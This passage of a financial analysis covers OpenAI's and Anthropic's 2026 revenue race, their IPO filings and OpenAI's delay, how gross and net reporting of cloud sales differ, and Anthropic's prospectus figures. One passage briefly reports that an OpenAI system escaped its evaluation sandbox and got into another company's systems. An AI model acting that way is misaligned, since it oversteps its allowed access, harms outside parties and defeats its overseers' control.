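| Mid-August 2026 | $40 billion | | Brockman's message to staff, through Axios |

Both companies calculate the figure by multiplying four weeks of sales by 13, though Anthropic multiplies monthly subscription sales by 12 instead.

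Anthropic's revenue probably overtook OpenAI's around the beginning of April, when it passed $30 billion and OpenAI's last reported figure was about $25 billion. The date is an inference because there is no OpenAI figure for that month. Anthropic was almost certainly ahead by May, when its $47 billion was already more than OpenAI would report in August. The two companies count cloud sales differently, but Anthropic would also be ahead under OpenAI's method. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that this method would lower the company's revenue by 6% to 10%, which would leave at least $42 billion in May.

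Dina reported in August that Anthropic's actual sales exceeded OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports from the prospectus that Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $11.56 billion. That equals about $46 billion a year, close to the annualized figure the company had given in May.

Forecasters had expected Anthropic to overtake OpenAI, but later than it did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, fitted a steady growth rate to each company's past revenue and got about 10 times a year for Anthropic and 3.4 times for OpenAI. At those rates, Anthropic would pass OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion in annualized revenue, with a 90% range from February 2026 to April 2027. Epoch AI also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to about seven times a year since July 2025,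 which would have moved the crossing to December 2026. Instead, Anthropic's growth sped up, and its annualized revenue rose more than fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026. Growth of 10 times a year would have multiplied it by about 2.6 over that period.

OpenAI lost its lead even though it was growing quickly. It had budgeted for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026, according to investor reports cited by Epoch AI, and its annualized revenue had already doubled by August. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion over the same period. Anthropic accounted for roughly three-quarters of the increase.

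## March to September 2026: both companies file, and OpenAI decides to wait

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in valuation within weeks of overtaking it in revenue. In March 2026, private investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion (Wheatley, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, 2026). In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Part of the gap is due to timing, because Anthropic's round came two months later and both companies' sales were growing fast.

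Both valuations include the new money. Some press reports instead put OpenAI at $730 billion, its value before investors added $122 billion. Altman reportedly wanted a $1 trillion valuation in an IPO, which was 37% above the lower figure but only 17% above the one that includes the new money.

### Three companies head for the stock market

In January, Fortune (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was aiming to list before Anthropic, in the fourth quarter of 2026, and had begun informal talks with banks. By spring, Altman still wanted to list in the fourth quarter but Friar was pushing for 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?*, which took the story from Gizmodo.

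Anthropic announced its filing first. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) said it had submitted a confidential draft S-1 that day, giving it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review". It had not set a price or number of shares, and the offering would depend on market conditions.

OpenAI announced its own filing a week later in a blunter notice, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote. It said it had not chosen a date and that a listing might take a while because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", which it did not name. OpenAI said it had submitted the draft "recently", so it may have filed before Anthropic did.

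On the same day, Altman told staff in a message that he expected OpenAI to go public "within the next year" and that filing now gave the company "optionality if we want to go sooner", according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. He added that OpenAI might be better off private if AI began to speed up its own development, because "technology and the world may change in surprising ways". The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* reported that part of the message but explained the delay differently, saying that a listing then might have lowered OpenAI's valuation because Anthropic was growing faster and OpenAI was still burning cash.

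Altman had allowed for a 2027 listing from the start, since a year from 8 June ran well into 2027. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* that bankers at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were still preparing for a listing as early as autumn 2026.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, was ahead of both. It had merged with his AI company, xAI, in February and was pitching itself to investors as an AI-focused space company, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). SpaceX went public in June, raising more than $85 billion in the largest IPO in history, and had a market value of $1.77 trillion on its first day. The shares rose to $202 the following week, then fell 24% to $153 by the close on 25 June. These figures come from 金融界's *SpaceX IPO后股价动荡 OpenAI倾向于推迟至明年上市* (2026), a Chinese summary of a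 New York Times report.

The SpaceX offering showed that investors could supply at least $60 billion, the minimum OpenAI had discussed raising, in a single offering and at a valuation well over $1 trillion. SpaceX kept all the money it had raised when its share price later fell. But people who had bought near the top lost about a quarter of their investment within days, and OpenAI's banks would soon have to approach many of the same investors.

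### The reports of a delay

On 25 June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards postponing its IPO until 2027, citing three people involved in the internal discussions. Two of them said OpenAI's advisers had warned that individual investors might not be very keen on the shares. Only one person, who had been in contact with Altman, said that the advisers had offered a choice between waiting until 2027 for a $1 trillion valuation and listing sooner at a lower one, and that Altman had refused to consider the lower valuation. Quartz (2026) gives much the same account. OpenAI declined to comment.

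Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI was considering a delay because technology shares had become volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). CNBC added that OpenAI had not yet held pre-IPO meetings with investors.

CNBC's David Faber doubted that OpenAI had changed its timing. He said on air that nobody had led him to believe the IPO was "absolutely a 2026 event", and that Altman had shown no particular urgency a few weeks earlier (Richmond, 2026, *OpenAI IPO May Not Be Coming Anytime Soon, Veteran Journalist Says*). Faber was right that OpenAI had never publicly promised a date, but both accounts can be true because the Times report concerned the private target that OpenAI's banks and lawyers had been working towards.

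Faber also could not see why SpaceX's share price should affect OpenAI. A link is plausible, since the two companies shared banks and would sell shares to many of the same investors. Still, two weeks of trading in June were a poor guide to what investors would pay in November.

Faber's third point was that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had fully built the finance, communications and compliance teams a public company needs, which made even a late-2026 listing ambitious. Anthropic listed that November, so the work could be done in five months. It is harder to judge from outside whether OpenAI could have done it as quickly.

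SoftBank, a Japanese technology group and one of OpenAI's largest investors, expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI shares by October, and the reports immediately pushed its own shares down by as much as 13%, as Dina (2026) writes in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. Shares in Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also slipped.

### Friar in August, Altman in September

At an all-hands meeting on 19 August, Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. CNBC reported the remarks, citing two people familiar with them, and Dina summarised its report. Friar called the IPO "a milestone, another fundraise" and said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility. She also told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first, because "we are running our own race". Gizmodo's *‘Another Fundraise’* notes that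 she had already taken a company public as chief executive of Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network.

Altman ruled out 2026 on Friday 11 September, in an interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell. "I would say not 2026," he told her. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, calls this the first on-the-record confirmation. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, gives the fullest account of his reasons:

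- **Safety.** Altman called this an "ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything that was happening with AI safety. OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend.
- **Cooperation.** AI companies and governments still had to work out how to act together on the risks.
- **Society.** The right time depended partly on how people were coping with the technology. "Society needs to contend with these models at each level of capability," he said.
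- **Freedom to act against shareholders.** OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Altman said this was why the company had put up with its complicated structure for so long.
- **No hurry.** OpenAI felt no pressure to list and was happy to wait.

He went further on the fourth point in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), which reports that he would have no problem defying his investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development.

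The interview came at the end of an alarming week for the industry. On Tuesday Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of acting irresponsibly. On Saturday Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". That summer, during an evaluation, one of OpenAI's systems had also escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and got into another company's systems. Altman called this OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI later paused training for two weeks and tightened its security.

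### Which reasons OpenAI gave, and which others supplied

Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, counts three successive explanations for the same 2027 date: valuation, readiness and safety. She adds that this does not make the safety explanation untrue. The explanations overlapped more than her count implies, and they came from different kinds of source:

| Reason for waiting | Who gave it | How it became known |
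|---|---|---|
| Some plans are easier for a private company | OpenAI, 8 June | Public notice |
| AI may change the world in surprising ways | Altman, 8 June | Leaked message to staff |
| Altman wants a $1 trillion valuation | One unnamed person, June | New York Times |
| Technology shares are volatile | Unnamed people, June | New York Times and Bloomberg |
| Finance and compliance teams are unfinished | Faber, June | His own judgement |
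| Anthropic is growing faster, and OpenAI is burning cash | The Decoder, June | Its own inference |
| OpenAI has enough money to choose its moment | Friar, 19 August | Leaked remarks to staff |
| Safety, and society's readiness | Altman, 11 September | Interview on the record |

Altman had told staff something close to his September safety argument in June, before the reports about valuation. In 2023 he said OpenAI would not go public because he might have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would disagree with, as Shin (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*. The concern is therefore older than any plan for an IPO. But he reportedly still wanted to list in late 2026, so something else must have changed between May and September.

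OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, before the accident became public in July and before Coxon resigned. Those events therefore cannot explain the original change of plan, though they may well explain why Altman went from keeping 2026 open to ruling it out. Market conditions and price fit the June decision better.

Price may have mattered even though Altman did not discuss it publicly. The rules on what a company may say before an IPO gave him a strong reason not to discuss what OpenAI's shares might be worth, but left him much freer to talk about safety. Garfinkle considered the safety fears valid but wondered whether it was easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns. She noted that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and were still waiting for a way to cash out.

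### The case for waiting

A private company can spend heavily without having to justify its losses to stock market investors every quarter. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to ThePrint, and its losses had widened sharply in the second quarter while Anthropic made a small operating profit. If OpenAI had listed that autumn, investors could have compared the two companies' accounts directly. New shareholders could not have replaced OpenAI's directors, but they could have pushed down the share price by selling, which would have made it harder to raise money and to keep staff who are paid partly in shares.

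OpenAI could also afford to wait, at least for a while. The $122 billion from its March round would have covered more than two years of computing at the 2026 rate, even without revenue. But that rate was rising, and the company had other large costs. By September it was seeking another private round, which suggests that the $122 billion was less adequate than Friar had implied, or that private money was easy to get.

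Staying private spared OpenAI only some of the scrutiny that listed companies face when they publish quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. Reporters had already obtained its second-quarter figures and compared them with Anthropic's, and OpenAI could not publish its full accounts in reply. Waiting did give OpenAI one advantage over Anthropic, because it could read its rival's prospectus, including costs and customer data, months before it had to publish its own.

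OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general already put the mission ahead of shareholders on questions of safety. A listing would not change that, but it would add practical pressure. If OpenAI stopped training a model for three months, its shares might fall the same day, shrinking employees' savings, and shareholders might sue over executives' earlier statements. A private company can pause more quietly, as OpenAI did that summer.

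Safety is another argument for listing. Altman told Fortune that AI companies should report and investigate serious accidents more openly. Public companies must tell investors about risks and events that could materially affect the value of their shares, so an IPO would have forced OpenAI to be more open in some of the ways he wanted.

Safety alone does not seem to explain OpenAI's decision to wait. OpenAI did not slow its commercial work that September. It had just released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and it launched a version of ChatGPT for banks the day before the interview. Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September, yet Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly six weeks later. If the danger made it unwise for any AI company to go public, it applied to Anthropic too. Altman could answer that OpenAI's circumstances were different, but he did not explain how.

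The hope of a higher price is easier to test, because annualized revenue gives two estimates of what OpenAI might have been worth. In March investors valued OpenAI at about 34 times its annualized revenue, using the $25 billion reported for February. At that multiple, the $40 billion that Brockman reported in mid-August would have made the company worth about $1.4 trillion. But in May investors valued Anthropic, which was growing faster, at only about 21 times its annualized revenue. At Anthropic's multiple, OpenAI would have been worth roughly $820 billion. Counting Anthropic's cloud sales the way OpenAI counts its own raises this estimate to about $910 billion at most.

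So by late summer a $1 trillion valuation looked modest compared with OpenAI's own history but too high compared with Anthropic. At Anthropic's multiple, OpenAI needed about $49 billion of annualized revenue to justify it. Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September that total annualized revenue had grown 20% between June and July, and enterprise revenue 32%, according to Estrada. On those figures OpenAI was perhaps a few months from the target, which supports a short delay better than a long one. This assumes that investors would keep paying the same multiple, which nobody could know.

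A higher price would have let existing shareholders keep less than one extra percentage point of the company. To raise $60 billion at a value of $852 billion before the new money, OpenAI would have had to sell 6.6% of the enlarged company, compared with 5.7% at $1 trillion. A bigger benefit was a margin of safety for the investors who had paid the March price. If OpenAI listed at $852 billion and its shares then fell 24%, as SpaceX's did from their peak, the company would be worth about $650 billion and those investors would have large losses.

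### The case for going early

The main argument against waiting was that other companies might raise the available money first. Fund managers have limited cash and often cap how much they hold in one industry. If they invested heavily in SpaceX and Anthropic, they might be able to buy less of OpenAI. Constellation Research's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* argued that third was a poor position for raising capital, especially as both AI companies needed enormous amounts.

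The evidence for a shortage of money was weak. Private investors had committed $187 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic between March and May, and SpaceX then raised more than $85 billion from the public. Brian White, a technology banker at Piper Sandler, thought other software companies were waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to list, and said "it's not a matter of if—just when" in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*. Banks earn fees from listings, so he had an interest in that view. The greater danger in September was a change in investor sentiment. Renewed fighting in the Iran war had pushed up oil prices and inflation forecasts, and markets were volatile. Listing early in such conditions can be valuable because the chance may disappear, but the company may also get a bad price for its shares.

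PitchBook made a broader case for listing quickly in its analyst note *OpenAI* (2026), subtitled "The IPO that cannot afford to wait". It gave the company a composite score of 4.2 and expected the score to fall. One component compares the company's valuation with the capital investors have put in. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation was 4.7 times the roughly $180 billion invested, and the ratio falls whenever invested capital grows by a larger percentage than the valuation. PitchBook also gave OpenAI 3 out of 10 for "governance optionality", its weakest score, and counted a public disagreement between Altman and Friar over spending against the company.

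One weakness in PitchBook's argument is that raising money lowers the ratio whether it is done privately or in an IPO, so the ratio alone does not favour either. The note also mentions the worry about lost coding and enterprise customers, which was stronger in spring, when OpenAI was falling behind. By September its business sales were growing faster than its total revenue, and if the recovery lasted, a delay would give it several more quarters of such growth to show investors.

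Listed shares are also useful for buying other companies and paying employees, because the recipients know what the shares are worth and can usually sell them once any restrictions end. In June, OpenAI arranged for staff to sell some of their shares at the $852 billion valuation, according to an anonymous source quoted by CNN, but such sales happen only when the company arranges them and finds buyers. OpenAI had lost several executives by August, and once Anthropic listed, it could offer recruits shares that they would eventually be able to sell on any trading day.

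A public price would also have settled arguments about what OpenAI was worth. By August the company was under pressure to justify its $852 billion valuation, and investors wanted a clearer view of its finances before it listed, Dina reported from CNBC. Without the full prospectus that would have provided this, they had to rely on leaked results and on annualized revenue figures that OpenAI released at times of its choosing.

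## October 2026: why OpenAI's reported revenue fell from $70 billion to $50 billion

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI appeared to have overtaken Anthropic in revenue. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 29 September, that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, to almost $70 billion. Business sales had more than doubled over the same period, and consumer sales had added more revenue in the quarter than in all of 2025. Anthropic's latest figure was about $65 billion, though that was for July.

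Nine days later, on 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualized revenue for September was just under $50 billion. Reuters and other outlets had earlier reported that OpenAI gave investors a figure approaching $70 billion at a separate event. Reuters confirmed the lower figure with one person familiar with the matter, in an article KSL republished as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

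According to unnamed sources in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), investors had wanted a figure they could compare directly with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners in full, and the $70 billion was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue in the same way. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Brockman repeated the 70% growth rate in Napa on 4 November.

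Readers could have noticed in September that the growth rate conflicted with earlier reports. If revenue rose 70% to $70 billion, it must have been about $41 billion at the beginning of July. But on 14 August, Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was only then about to pass $40 billion. Brockman said that month that the figure had risen more than 20% in July, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*, so it was probably no more than $33 billion at the start of July.

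The $50 billion figure fits the earlier ones much better. OpenAI told the same investors that annualized revenue had grown 77% in the third quarter, which implies a starting point of about $28 billion. Its second-quarter sales were $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year. The $70 billion may have been accurate as a gross figure, but it was not comparable with August's $40 billion. Comparing the two gives growth of 75% in six weeks, most of which came from the change of method.

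### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq index fell 1.25% on 8 October, its worst day since mid-August, and the broader S&P 500 fell 0.5%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 8%. Oracle, which has large computing contracts with OpenAI, lost 5.5%, and the chipmakers Intel and Nvidia lost 5.3% and 2.9%. Both indexes had opened lower before the Financial Times published its report and fell further afterwards, so the report explains only part of the day's losses.

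OpenAI had not lost any customers or money that day. Still, a supplier such as Oracle had reason to care about the difference, because OpenAI can pay its bills only from money it receives. The difference should matter less to Nvidia, because running OpenAI's models on another company's cloud also requires chips, whichever company records the sale.

### Gross and net reporting

Under US accounting rules, how much of a sale a company may count as revenue depends on whether it controls the service before the customer receives it. A company that controls the service is the principal and records the full price, while one that arranges for someone else to provide it is an agent and records only its fee. For example, a shop that buys books and resells them is a principal, but a website that passes bookings to hotels for a commission is usually an agent.

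Control is often hard to identify in a digital service, so the rules list some signs of it, none of which is decisive on its own. The principal is usually mainly responsible for delivering what the customer bought, can set the price, and bears the risk of being left with unsold stock.

A company can also license its technology to a partner, which uses it to sell its own service. The partner is then the company's customer, so the company records the royalty as revenue, not what the partner's customers pay.

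Suppose a customer buys $100 worth of a model's output through a cloud provider. The provider keeps $20 and passes on $80 to the AI company, which spends $50 on computing. Ignoring all other costs, the AI company's accounts would look like this:

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Computing | $50 | $50 |
| Gross profit (revenue minus computing) | $50 | $30 |
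| Gross margin | 50% | 37.5% |
| Cloud provider's share, as a selling expense | $20 | none |
| Operating profit | $30 | $30 |
| Operating margin | 30% | 37.5% |

The company makes $30 either way. Gross reporting raises its revenue by a quarter and lowers its operating margin. It also raises its gross margin, because the company records the provider's share as a selling expense, which gross margin excludes. If the company treated that share as a direct cost of the sale, its gross margin would be 30%.

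The choice can affect a valuation if investors apply a fixed multiple to revenue. At 20 times revenue, this sale would add $2,000 to the company's value under gross reporting and $1,600 under net reporting, even though the profit is the same.

### How each company counts cloud sales

Anthropic reports sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces as gross revenue. Its draft prospectus put its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google at about $2.16 billion, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. Reuters calculated that the two companies kept about $351 million of this, or 16 cents of every dollar. Anthropic records their share under "sales, marketing and partner" expenses, as in the example.

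Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the prices and is responsible for the service. But the cloud companies do much of the work, including billing. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. Collecting the money does not make a company the principal, but it shows why accountants could disagree about who controls the sale. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

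In June, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. The providers' share in 2025 was far less than that, at about 8% of Anthropic's revenue. At the same percentage, their share of the $47 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic announced in May 2026 would be almost $4 billion, so the complaint was fair by then, though the effect was still small relative to Anthropic's total.

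OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. In 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's share of Microsoft's sales of its models made up just 5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. Microsoft stopped paying that share under the April 2026 amendment. Reuters wrote that OpenAI's figure excludes sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, whereas Mills said it includes OpenAI's share of certain partner sales. Both would be right if OpenAI counts only the part of those sales that it receives.

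"Net" here refers only to how OpenAI counts sales by its partners. OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue, and in 2024 The Information noted that its annualized figure for OpenAI did not subtract such payments. If the $50 billion is calculated the same way, it includes some money that OpenAI must pass on to Microsoft.

Anthropic's auditor has evidently accepted gross reporting, at least for the full years to 2025, because an S-1 must include audited annual accounts. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) describes the filing as the first largely audited view of a leading AI company's finances, but criticises it for omitting Anthropic's sales through each cloud provider and its payments to each. Without those figures, outsiders can calculate the providers' average share of 16% but cannot tell whether Microsoft keeps more than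 Amazon.

The SEC let Anthropic's registration take effect in November, so its staff evidently did not insist on net reporting. This was not an endorsement, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* had predicted that the choice between principal and agent would be a focus of the review. The letters between the SEC and Anthropic should show whether it was, but the SEC waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect to release them, so they will be available in mid-December at the earliest.

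Mills writes that both companies comply with US accounting rules. OpenAI has not published audited accounts, so outsiders cannot check this or see what its auditor has accepted.

### Why the adjustment was so large

Moving from net to gross reporting adds only the money that partners keep. For Anthropic, that is about 8% of revenue, because partners keep 16 cents of each dollar on roughly half its sales. For OpenAI, the same adjustment raised revenue from $50 billion to $70 billion, an increase of 40%.

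OpenAI's partners must have been keeping more than 16% of what they sold. To keep $20 billion a year at that rate, they would have needed to sell $125 billion of its products, and even the higher figure for OpenAI's total revenue was $70 billion.

The agreement with Microsoft could explain the difference. If Microsoft passes none of its resale revenue to OpenAI, a gross figure would include all of those sales and a net figure would exclude them. Resales of $20 billion a year would then account for the whole gap. This is an inference, since neither company has published a breakdown, and Reuters' source said only that the discrepancy "mainly" arose from the attempt to match Anthropic's method.

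If the inference is right, the $70 billion was not a good comparison with Anthropic's figure. Anthropic counts the full price because it considers itself the principal. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers under a licence, and it may well be the principal in those sales. An accountant applying Anthropic's reasoning to OpenAI's contracts might therefore leave those sales out of OpenAI's revenue altogether. The $70 billion would then be closer to a measure of what customers spend on OpenAI's technology than of OpenAI's revenue.

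### How OpenAI annualizes its revenue

The $50 billion and $70 billion figures are both annualized, so they also depend on how OpenAI converts recent sales into a yearly rate. OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of customers' metered use based on recent data, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The projection assumes that customers will keep using the models at the same rate and price.

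Take a company with 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and other customers who used $300 million worth of its models in the past month. The subscriptions are worth $2.4 billion a year and the metered use $3.6 billion, so the company's annualized revenue is $6 billion. Its actual sales over the next year could be quite different:

- If prices for metered use fall by a quarter, and 5% of subscribers leave each month without being replaced, it will sell only about $4.5 billion.
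- If metered use grows by 10% a month and subscriptions stay level, it will sell about $9.5 billion.

Falling prices were a real possibility. Benzinga cites a Silicon Data index in which prices for leading American models fell by almost a quarter in the weeks after mid-July. Metered customers can also leave. Kahn (2026) stresses this risk for Anthropic in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, because the company's own computing contracts run for years. Anthropic is more exposed to this risk than OpenAI because it expects metered use to supply the vast majority of its revenue for the foreseeable future, as 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026) reports from the draft prospectus.

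Annualized revenue is more likely to be too low a projection when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and Rijo reports that the company then sold $16.3 billion in the next six months. OpenAI's $50 billion had barely changed by the end of November, so the projection was about right at that point.

Annualized revenue also depends on the period used to calculate it. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* (Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, 2024) defines it as one month's sales multiplied by 12. By that method, a company that sells a steady $10 million of metered use a day would have annualized revenue of $3.36 billion in a 28-day February and $3.72 billion in March, an 11% rise without any change in daily sales. Multiplying four weeks of sales by 13 avoids this problem.

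### Which comparisons are sound

It is best to compare the two companies' sales over the same quarter, because these figures involve no projection and need adjusting only for how cloud sales are counted. Anthropic's revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 would be between $10.4 billion and $10.9 billion after the 6% to 10% reduction for net reporting, still more than one and a half times OpenAI's $6.7 billion.

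Growth rates are comparable if they cover the same periods and neither company changes how it calculates revenue. OpenAI's 77% for the third quarter compares annualized revenue at the end of the quarter with that at the start. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter growth as 45%, from $11.56 billion to $16.8 billion, but this compares the whole quarter's sales with the previous quarter's. Landymore puts OpenAI's growth between the two quarters at 50%, so on this closer comparison OpenAI was growing only slightly faster than Anthropic.

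Annualized figures can show which company is ahead when the gap is large. Under net reporting, Anthropic's $65 billion for July would have been roughly $59 billion to $61 billion, more than OpenAI's $50 billion for September. The size of the lead is less certain because the figures are two months apart. Comparing OpenAI's $70 billion with Anthropic's $65 billion does not reliably show even which company was ahead, because OpenAI's figure was for a later month and may have included sales that Anthropic's method would leave out.

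OpenAI's and Anthropic's gross margins cannot be compared until OpenAI shows where it records its partners' share and its payments to Microsoft. Operating profits and losses in dollars are safer to compare, because they are the same under gross and net reporting. Both companies must still treat share-based pay the same way, and Mills warned that the second-quarter profit Anthropic first reported to investors excluded it.

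## October 2026: what Anthropic's prospectus disclosed

Anthropic's S-1, filed on 26 October 2026, disclosed a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million, counting share-based pay as a cost. On 2 November Anthropic amended the filing to add its third-quarter results, which showed an operating loss of $567 million, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). All the 2026 accounts are interim and unaudited.

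### Revenue, costs and cash

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. It sold more in the third quarter than in the entire first half.

| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating result | Loss of $1.67 billion | Profit of $0.97 billion | Loss of $0.57 billion |
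| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 11% |

The first-quarter amounts are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter amounts. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and non-cash donations. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives this margin for the first two quarters. Mowshowitz took the third-quarter figure from Bloomberg before Anthropic published its full results.

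Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on two costs. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and it recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The computing bill is more likely to affect future quarters, because Anthropic had to pay it in cash and may need such capacity again. Multi-year contracts would have avoided only part of that bill. If short-term capacity costs 50% more than long-term capacity, for instance, the extra cost was about $1.7 billion.

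Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. It fell from about twice the company's revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55%, or roughly $9.0 billion, in the first half of 2026, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it was $5.6 billion, or 48% of revenue, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The share fell because Anthropic had committed to much of this capacity in advance, so the cost did not rise with each new sale.

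Kahn says only $2.4 billion of the money went on serving paying customers in the half-year, which leaves about $6.6 billion, mainly for training, research and free users. He also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but adding that to the $2.4 billion would make 74% of revenue, well above Zinner's 55%. The $9.7 billion may be total research spending, including staff.

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. Its operating costs for the first half were about $17.0 billion, of which about $8.0 billion went on things other than computing. At the 2025 rate, the cloud providers' share of sales would have accounted for about $1.3 billion of that $8.0 billion. Staff therefore cost at most about $6.7 billion, and probably much less, because that sum also covered marketing, legal fees and donations.

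Anthropic generated $3.9 billion of cash from its operations in the first half, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier. Operations generated cash despite an operating loss of $693 million, partly because about $2.3 billion of costs were share-based pay and donations that required no cash. Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own equipment.

Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*, puts Anthropic's cash at $112.4 billion, while Mowshowitz puts it at $131 billion, possibly because he includes investments that Anthropic could quickly sell. Both say the company had raised about $141 billion from investors. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has spent very little money, because by his figure it had used only about $10 billion of that since its founding.

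### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Most of it, $72.4 billion, came from an increase in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares instead of cash repayment.

The charge arises in steps. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into 100 million shares, and the shares are worth $10 each:

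1. At first the note is worth about $1 billion, whether the investor takes the cash or the shares. The company records a debt of $1 billion.
2. The share price rises to $40. The investor could now convert the note into shares worth $4 billion, so the note itself is worth about $4 billion.
3. The company values the note at its current price in each set of accounts, so it raises the recorded debt from $1 billion to $4 billion.
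4. The extra $3 billion counts as a loss, although the company has paid nobody.
5. When the investor converts, the debt disappears and the company issues 100 million shares. It never pays the $4 billion.

A company can therefore report a large loss because its share price has risen quickly. A fall in the price would produce a profit. Ordinary shares have no such effect, because a company does not revalue them in its accounts when their price changes.

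According to Fortune (2026), Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $42.2 billion, based on investors' $380 billion valuation of Anthropic in February. In May, investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion, excluding new money. If the notes rose in proportion, they were then worth about $100 billion. That $58 billion increase would account for most of Anthropic's charge, although the exact amount depends on the notes' terms and on how many shares Anthropic issued in between.

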